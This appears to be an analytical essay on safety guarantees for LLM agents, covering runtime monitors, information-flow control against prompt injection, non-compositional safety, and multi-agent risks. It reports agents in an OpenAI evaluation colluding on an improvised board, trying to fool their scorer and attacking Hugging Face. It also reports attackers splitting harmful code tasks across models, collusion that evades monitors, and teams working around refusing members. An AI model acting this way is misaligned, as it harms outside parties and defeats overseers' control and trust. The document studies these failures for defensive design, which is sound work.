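*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which intervenes during generation. When the network writes a tool call, a solver checks whether the run could still obey every rule with that call added. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the network write another. With open models, it can go back to an earlier point in the reply. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C requests a complete new reply.

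Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The rules can refer to facts in a database as well as to earlier calls, so the proof assumes that no other process changes those facts during the run. In the office, this assumption would fail if a colleague reclassified a file as confidential after Agent-C had checked it but before the assistant mailed it.

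"Complies" also has a limited meaning here, because the theorem about whole runs covers only those that end normally. Suppose a rule requires a log entry after every confidential read. Agent-C permits the read because the entry could still follow. If the network never writes the entry, the run ends in an error state, but the assistant has already read the file. For a simple obligation like this one, the company would do better to have the scaffold write the log entry.

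In ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules from 93 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules from 77 to 80 per cent. That share rose more for the open model Qwen3-32B, from 26 to 53 per cent. In 17 retail tasks where a user tried to get something the rules forbid, Sonnet caused harm in 29 per cent of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. But a run counted as harmful only if it also broke the rules, so perfect compliance guaranteed a harm rate of zero.

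Retrying can weaken a guarantee about the network. Suppose that in some context the network requests a forbidden call with probability $p$, and some other action that is harmful but permitted with probability $q$. If the scaffold simply draws new replies until one is permitted, the probability of the harmful action becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-p}$$

Suppose a planted instruction makes the network request a forbidden mail 99.9 per cent of the time, and the harmful permitted action has a probability of one in a million. The retries raise that probability to one in a thousand. This formula doesn't describe Agent-C exactly, because Agent-C penalises choices it has already rejected. Our first guarantee assumed that the scaffold samples from the network's distribution. A scaffold that filters replies violates that assumption, so the company has to recalculate the bound.

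### Following the data

The company's rule also blocks harmless mail, such as the lunch order to the caterer. A more precise rule would track the confidential data. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this in a system with two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the first model sees only the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan as a short program. The second model, which has no tools, reads emails and other untrusted data to extract whatever the plan needs, such as an address. The system records where each value came from and who may read it, and ordinary code checks these records before each tool call. Text planted in an email can therefore change the value the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

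*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model read more data. FIDES shows the model any tool result that wouldn't restrict its later actions, and hides the rest in variables that the model can refer to by name. Each piece of data has two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

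With this system, the sales figure in the notes file would still have its list of permitted readers, and the mail tool could block an email that sent it to the consultant. The lunch order could be sent as long as the sales file stayed in its variable while the assistant wrote the order.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent confidential data from flowing directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. They don't claim to prevent leaks through the agent's decisions. Suppose the assistant sends the consultant a public price list only if the department met its sales target. The email contains nothing confidential, but its arrival reveals that the department met the target. Ruling out such leaks would require noninterference. The researchers consider that too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after a confidential read, which the company's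 blunt rule nearly does.

CaMeL and FIDES were designed to stop attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that both designs trust the user, the planning model and the tools. They don't address cases where the model misreads its task or makes something up. In the paper's own tests, a tool could send data if either every recipient was allowed to read it or no untrusted data had influenced the decision to send it. In the leak we started with, the employee's request and the sales figure both came from inside the company, so the second condition would have let the email to the consultant through. To stop it, the company would have to require the first condition every time.

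With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a simple agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used the reasoning model o1. But designs of this type can lose up to 30 per cent of tasks compared with unrestricted agents.

Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair, because agents without such labels normally ask a person to approve risky actions. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent on o3-mini could finish without approval. An agent that always asked before consequential actions finished 24.3 per cent, FIDES finished 50.1 per cent, and their extension of FIDES, which tells the planning model about the policies, finished 59.1 per cent. The researchers assumed that a person asked for approval would recognise and stop an attack, but people who see many requests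 may start approving them without reading them.

Two papers differ on how much engineers can prove about CaMeL's plans in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that the plans use a form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make analysis difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues show that some analysis is possible. They turn each plan into a finite diagram and check it against rules about the whole run, such as that every open security ticket must eventually be closed. CaMeL's own checks cover one call at a time and can't easily express such rules. The analysis keeps the diagram finite by allowing a loop to repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan.

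### What the rules leave to the network

Even if the company's monitor enforces the rules on tool calls perfectly, the assistant can still tell the board that sales rose six per cent when they fell. The rules allow it to read the file and answer the board, and no rule about tool calls distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

Other requirements depend on what words mean. If the company doesn't want the assistant to promise discounts, it could block every email that contains the word "discount". This would stop "we can't offer a discount" and let through "we'll take ten per cent off". A second language model could judge the meaning, but then enforcing the rule would depend on a network again.

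A false tool description causes a different kind of failure. Suppose the print tool's description mentions only the office printer, but the supplier now sends large jobs to an outside print shop. The assistant prints the sales file, the tool reports success, and no mail has gone out. Neither Soteria's postcondition check nor a proof about the network would help here, so someone has to inspect the tool. The check examines only the result the tool returns, and the network gets no information about where the print job went.

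The company therefore has little reason to spend its first research effort on proving that the network never requests a forbidden mail. Three other properties would be more valuable:

- **Accurate answers.** When an employee asks for the third-quarter figure, the network reports that figure and not another one from the same file. Code can check that a number appears somewhere in the file, but in free text it often can't tell which quarter the number belongs to.
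- **Resistance to planted text when extracting a value.** FIDES can allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document to influence an important action, on the grounds that the document controls only one bit. But one bit is enough to decide whether the company pays an invoice.
- **Restraint after a refusal.** If the monitor blocks a mail, the network doesn't look for a permitted way to the same result, such as putting the sales figures into the title of a public calendar entry. Engineers can block each route they think of, while a property of the network could also cover the others.

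The second property may be the most realistic target for interpretability. The model that extracts the answer has no tools and does no planning. It receives one document and one question, and its answer has a fixed form. Researchers would still have to account for anything an attacker might write in the document, but not for months of notes or the results of earlier actions. For the third property, the domain would have to include the monitor's refusal messages.

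### When the surroundings are not as specified

A proof based on code outside the network depends entirely on facts about that code and everything connected to it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The tests relied on isolation from the outside world, which was missing.

This was a failed assumption about the environment. Isolation allows testers to permit actions they would never permit on a real system. Without isolation, the same permissions apply to real targets, even if the network and the written rules are unchanged. A monitor that reads only tool calls may not detect the difference, because a call may not show whether its target is real.

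If a premise like this can be false, a network property that duplicates an outside rule is still useful. A network that reliably avoided forbidden mail would protect the company even if the company's monitor were switched off by mistake. But the two protections need to rest on different assumptions. A network that avoided the mail only because the monitor's messages repeat the rule would fail when the monitor did. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also stopped relying on isolation as its only protection.

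The company can also test the network's surroundings without running the network. The proof allows the network to output anything, so it must still hold if a simple script takes the network's place. The script opens a test file labelled confidential, then tries every available tool to send the text to an outside address that the company controls. If the text arrives, the proof has a false premise. For an evaluation that is meant to be isolated, the script could request a harmless page from an outside server before the model starts. Any reply would show that the evaluation is not isolated. The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes a tool or a setting. The tests cover only the routes that the script's author thought of, and a capable network may find others.

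## Several agents acting together

The company's monitor can't detect one route, in which the second office assistant can mail out sales figures that it received in a message. Someone who checked each assistant separately would find nothing wrong.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that several properties people want from AI don't carry over from parts to wholes. One is being understandable. Engineers understand how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, and how to program that processor to train a neural network, but they still don't understand what goes on inside the trained network. Another is being a mere tool. No transistor pursues a goal, but if an AI that pursues goals is possible at all, engineers can build it out of transistors.

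Wentworth applies the same argument to alignment and to corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), but allows an exception. If all the agents in an organisation want it to behave well and are capable enough to predict how their actions will combine, each can choose its own actions accordingly. The exception doesn't cover agents that understand only their own small part. A person who watched a single logic gate while a malicious program ran would see nothing suspicious. He expects the problem to get worse as the number of pieces grows, which counts against plans to have thousands of researchers explain one circuit each.

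Some who disagree with him reply that nobody expects these properties to carry over automatically. They argue that engineers can choose parts and connections that keep the whole understandable, as they already do with complicated machines. They see the main danger as that systems nobody understands may be equally powerful and much easier to build. Others doubt that people understand large existing systems well enough to give firm guarantees about them.

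Much of this disagreement is about interfaces. Plans for teams of agents that talk to each other often rely on ordinary language being a good interface. Wentworth thinks it is a poor one, because a customer may fail to explain what they want even when they and the seller agree on what every word means.

The argument shows only that these properties can fail to carry over. The company's rule carried over in the earlier proofs because a confidentiality label has one fixed meaning and ordinary code can copy it. Neither is true of a free-text message from one assistant to another.

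### Two safe agents and an unsafe pair

Spera (2026), in the preprint *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a mathematical version of the problem. Spera describes an agent by its set of capabilities and uses a hypergraph to represent how capabilities lead to others. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, an arrow in a hypergraph can start from several capabilities at once, and it applies only if all of them are present. In an example about booking a trip, an agent can book a flight only once it has both found the best price and checked the visa requirements.

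The closure of a set of capabilities $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

For the office, let $u_1$ be the ability to open confidential files, $u_2$ the ability to send outside mail, and $f$ the forbidden ability to leak a file. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together lead to $f$. If the first assistant has only $u_1$ and the second has only $u_2$, then

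$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Spera's central theorem is that two agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, and the example of the two assistants is the full proof. Any such example requires a rule with more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, any path to $f$ would start from a single capability, and an agent with that capability would already be unsafe alone.

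Joint preconditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections in which agents use several tools, and found joint preconditions in 42.6 per cent of them (47.4 per cent in one collection and 36.5 per cent in the other). An automated method identified the preconditions in the first collection, and Spera had not yet repeated the count on two further collections. The figure includes ordinary dependencies, like the one between visas and flights, so it doesn't measure how often agents could combine to do harm.

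Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians have long known that facts can together imply things that none of them implies alone, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. Spera claims that applying this to AI agents is new. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods, which is a reason to read the paper's larger claims carefully.

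One of those claims is that an architecture has no formal guarantee for the whole system if it relies only on checks of single components. This is true of checks that test only whether a component can cause harm by itself, but not of contracts. For example, "the first assistant can't leak a file" holds on the assumption that no partner sends its messages outside. A contract has to state that assumption, and an engineer who tries to verify it will notice that the second assistant has a mail tool.

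Spera's own remedy also involves reasoning from parts to wholes. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one capability makes it safe. Spera proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimally unsafe set. Anyone with a list of those sets and a list of each agent's capabilities can therefore work out whether the group is safe, even though a yes-or-no verdict on each agent would not be enough.

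The paper also claims that checking whether a given set is minimally unsafe is computationally hard. This appears to be a mistake, because Spera's fast algorithm can compute the closure of the set, and then the closure with each capability left out in turn. For ten capabilities, that takes eleven calculations. Listing all the minimally unsafe sets could still be hard, since there may be a huge number of them.

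When we pool the capabilities, we also assume that the agents can pass everything to each other. If we add the channel between the assistants as a third precondition, the minimally unsafe set is *open confidential files*, *send outside mail* and *exchange messages*. The company can make the pair safe by removing any one of the three.

### Combining safe models on purpose

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had already found this pattern in experiments. In one, an attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write good code but refused to include the flaw, while Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, was usually willing but rarely succeeded.

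The researchers asked Opus for a secure program without mentioning the flaw, and then asked Llama to edit the flaw in. This succeeded in 43 per cent of 300 cases, whereas neither model got above about 3 per cent alone. The gain was smaller for weak models that were already fairly capable: Mistral 7B went from about 24 to 50 per cent with help from Opus. (GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

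For tasks that people find hard to split up, Jones and colleagues had the weak model do the splitting. It generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the harmful task.

In Spera's terms, skill and willingness are joint preconditions, and each model supplied one. A proof that Opus never writes deliberately flawed code would have remained true throughout. A stricter guarantee about Opus could not easily have helped either, because an attacker's request for a secure program may look identical to an honest programmer's.

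A developer who releases a model to the public doesn't know which other models people will combine it with. The company with the two assistants is better off, because it decides which agents they can talk to.

### Aligned agents in an organisation

A team of agents can be less aligned than a single agent even without an attacker. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to a model working alone and to a team of agents running on that model. Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal and were based on real US enforcement cases. In one, the goal was to increase a regional bank's profits, a problem that a lender had once solved through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved programming and had a built-in conflict, such as recommending news articles when the false ones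 attract the most views.

On average, the teams served the business goals better than the single agent but followed ethical guidelines less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model scored the proposals using criteria adapted from the published principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from found the same difference, although their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's.

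Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher. They found that team members concentrated on narrow parts of the problem and lost sight of the ethical constraints on the whole, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Adding simple reviews didn't eliminate the difference.

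The researchers conclude that "alignment does not compose by default". They chose tasks where profit and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model shows the gap. The result fits what Wentworth expects of agents that can't see the whole. It doesn't test his exception, which requires every agent to understand how the parts will combine.

When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. This is a problem for any guarantee of the form "the network refuses harmful tasks". Suppose each of five agents would refuse a task 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the team works around anyone who refuses. The task stops only if all five refuse, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. Copies of one model won't refuse independently, so the real figure would be higher, but the task would still be stopped less often than if one agent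 worked alone. The scaffold could preserve the effect of a refusal by suspending the task when any agent refuses and referring it to an employee.

### How claims spread between agents

Agents also change what other agents believe. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent that some of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. As more peers accepted it, the probability stayed low at first and then rose steeply. For a plausible claim, the probability passed one half once three peers had accepted if the prompt described them as experts, but it took more than nine if the prompt described them as unreliable. Agents that the prompt described as very sceptical never accepted the claim.

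They then connected 30 agents in a network. When a claim was moderately plausible, almost all the agents accepted it in some runs and almost none did in others, even with the same starting conditions, so a single test run could be misleading. In another experiment, they raised the share of agents that never gave up the claim until the rest accepted it. When they lowered that share back to zero, the network still accepted the claim. Each agent believed it because the others did, much as each of the two properties in the unsound circular proof depends on the other.

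These were small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and they answered in one word without seeing anyone's reasons. Stronger models that can check a claim may behave differently. Still, the steep rise limits what a test of a single agent can show. If the office assistant ignores one message saying that labels from the Leeds office are out of date, it may still accept the claim after eight such messages, even though all eight senders may have read the same planted file.

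Agents can pass preferences to one another, as well as claims. *Contagion Networks* (2026) argues that a network of agents can converge on one way of solving problems, even if each agent behaves as expected on its own.

Fewer connections between agents would slow the spread of errors, but agents also use their connections to catch errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) proves that some types of network can't both contain errors and catch them reliably. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each neighbour gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, independently. An agent that follows the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time with three neighbours and 94 per cent with five. Now suppose an agent that has accepted an error passes it to each neighbour with probability 0.3. With three neighbours it infects 0.9 others on average, so the error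 dies out. With five it infects 1.5, so the error can spread. A system that needs 94 per cent accuracy therefore can't have few enough connections to make errors die out.

The calculation assumes that an agent with more neighbours sends more messages. If each agent can send only a fixed number in total, extra neighbours no longer make it easier for an error to take hold, at least when all the agents are alike. A scaffold can enforce such a limit.

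*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording where each claim came from, because errors build up when agents treat each other's outputs as premises and store them without checking. With this record, the scaffold could trace all eight messages about Leeds to one file and count them as a single piece of evidence.

### Reading several networks at once

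Interpretability researchers could also look for signs of cooperation across several networks. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of agents in simulated committees, where some members had secret instructions to steer the decision together. Their method scores each agent and combines the scores into one for the group.

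There are several ways to combine evidence from the agents, because it isn't known which of them are colluding. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more. The monitor can look for the most suspicious group or average over all the groups. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best in every case.

Another test of the probes used a blackjack game in which agents secretly signalled information about the cards. On each of four models, the best method scored the colluding run higher than the honest run in 99 to 100 per cent of pairs. Claude Sonnet, which read only the messages, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even when given examples. The probes worked less well when agents had started colluding without being instructed to.

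Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, pointed out that every colluder in such tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well on the test by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. The table shows how often each probe scored an agent that colluded higher than one that didn't. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

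| Probe and comparison | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Published probe: colluders against refusers | 46% |
| Probe trained with refusers: instruction in the context | 100% |
| The same probe: instruction removed | 61% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely: instruction removed | 73% |
| Agents fine-tuned to collude, against honest ones: no instruction | 99.5% |

The activations seem to contain some information about an agent's decision, but much less than the original scores suggested. The probe trained on free choices caught only 45 per cent of attempts when its threshold allowed one false alarm per hundred honest episodes. The last result is much better, though Mohsin and Rahman warn that the probe may be detecting some other trace of the fine-tuning.

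Monitoring the conversation was also limited, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also cite work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

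A combined score would not be enough for a proof. In the earlier coin-flip example, each assistant's mail looked random, and only the two together revealed the secret. A plan could be divided between two networks in the same way, so that neither contains anything suspicious. Scoring the networks separately and adding up the results would miss it. Part of a plan may also be stored in a shared file, outside every network.

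### Copies of one network

If both office assistants run on the same neural network, the company needs only one proof about it. The proof concerns the weights, which are the same in every copy, so it covers any further copies too. But each copy's contexts must lie within the proof's domain, and those contexts now include messages written by other copies.

Assistants that run on copies of the same network also share any flaws it has. Suppose a certain passage of text makes the network output a request to send a forbidden email and also repeat the passage in its next message to another assistant. The passage can then spread from one copy to the next, whereas it might not work on a different network. A useful guarantee would therefore limit what the network passes on as well as what it does itself.

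Copies can even coordinate without exchanging messages, so cutting the connection between them doesn't prevent coordination. Suppose two isolated assistants must each name a file, and could cooperate if they chose the same name. Two agents that picked at random from a million names would agree about once in a million tries. But copies with the same context have the same probabilities for every reply. If the network picks a particular name 60 per cent of the time, both copies pick it 36 per cent of the time.

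In the attacks that Jones and colleagues studied, copies of one model were no more useful than a single copy, because an attacker can ask the same model again in a new session. This suggests that testers can look for some combined failures with only one model by dividing a harmful task into pieces, giving each piece to a separate session, and checking the combined results. They also have to give the sessions different tools and roles, since the teams that Shen and colleagues tested ran on one model and still behaved differently from that model alone.

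### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 of the agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

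The channel ran through a shared service from which the agents could install software. Through it, agents could see traces of what others had installed, even before any of them tried to communicate, which is a failure of noninterference. The service was part of the interface between the agents, though nobody had designed it to be. An engineer who modelled the agents as separate systems would have left it out, and every proof based on that model would have had a false premise.

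The agents' behaviour wasn't independent either, because they read the same board. Suppose earlier tests had shown that an isolated agent joins such an attack one time in a hundred. Among 1,200 independent agents, we would expect about 12 to join, and 700 would be practically impossible. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack joined in. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal model, so whatever persuaded one of them was likely to persuade others.

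Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but thought it would help the group. By pooling what they found, they reached some goals that METR believes they could not have reached alone, which is the effect Spera's theorem describes.

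Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others. A safety argument that relied on each agent acting only to raise its own score would have failed too. One researcher suggested that earlier training to collaborate might explain this behavior, but METR didn't investigate that explanation.

METR's account is limited because the investigators couldn't question the internal model and some of the records were missing. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and instances of that model had taken part in the attack.

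### A contract for the second assistant

The company can now write down what the second assistant must do. Call a session confidential once the assistant has read a confidential file or a labelled note, or received a labelled message. The contract's assumption has two parts:

- every message that the first assistant sends from a confidential session has a label;
- nothing from the first assistant reaches the second by any other route, such as a shared folder or calendar.

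As long as this holds, the second assistant guarantees that:

- once its own session is confidential, it sends no outside mail;
- every note it saves and every message it sends from that session has a label;
- it never treats a message from another assistant as permission. If the first assistant writes that an employee has approved a mail, the scaffold checks its own record of approvals.

The scaffold can enforce all of this with ordinary code. It attaches the labels itself, so they are included even if the network would have left them out, for example after processing another agent's claim that labels are out of date.

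The first assistant also receives messages from the second, so it needs the same contract with the roles reversed. Each contract then relies on the other, but the repaired circular rule allows this. Neither assistant can be the first to break its contract, because every message it has received until then is correctly labelled. Its scaffold therefore detects when the session is confidential, attaches the labels and blocks outside mail. The same argument holds for any number of assistants with this scaffold.

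The contract will sometimes block useful work, because a single labelled message stops the second assistant from writing to customers for the rest of the session. If that happens too often, the company can reserve one assistant for outside mail and have the channel reject any labelled message addressed to it. That assistant could then keep writing to customers, but it could never use a confidential figure, even when an employee wanted it to.

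Labels also don't show whether a message is true. The scaffold can attach a reference to the source file, so that the second assistant can look up a figure there, if it has permission, instead of relying on the first assistant's message.

The assumption that there is no other route is the easiest to get wrong, as OpenAI's evaluation showed. The company can test it by replacing the networks with two simple scripts. One writes a random string everywhere the first assistant can write, including file names and software requests, and the other searches everything the second assistant can read. If the string appears without a label, the company has found a channel that its contract left out.
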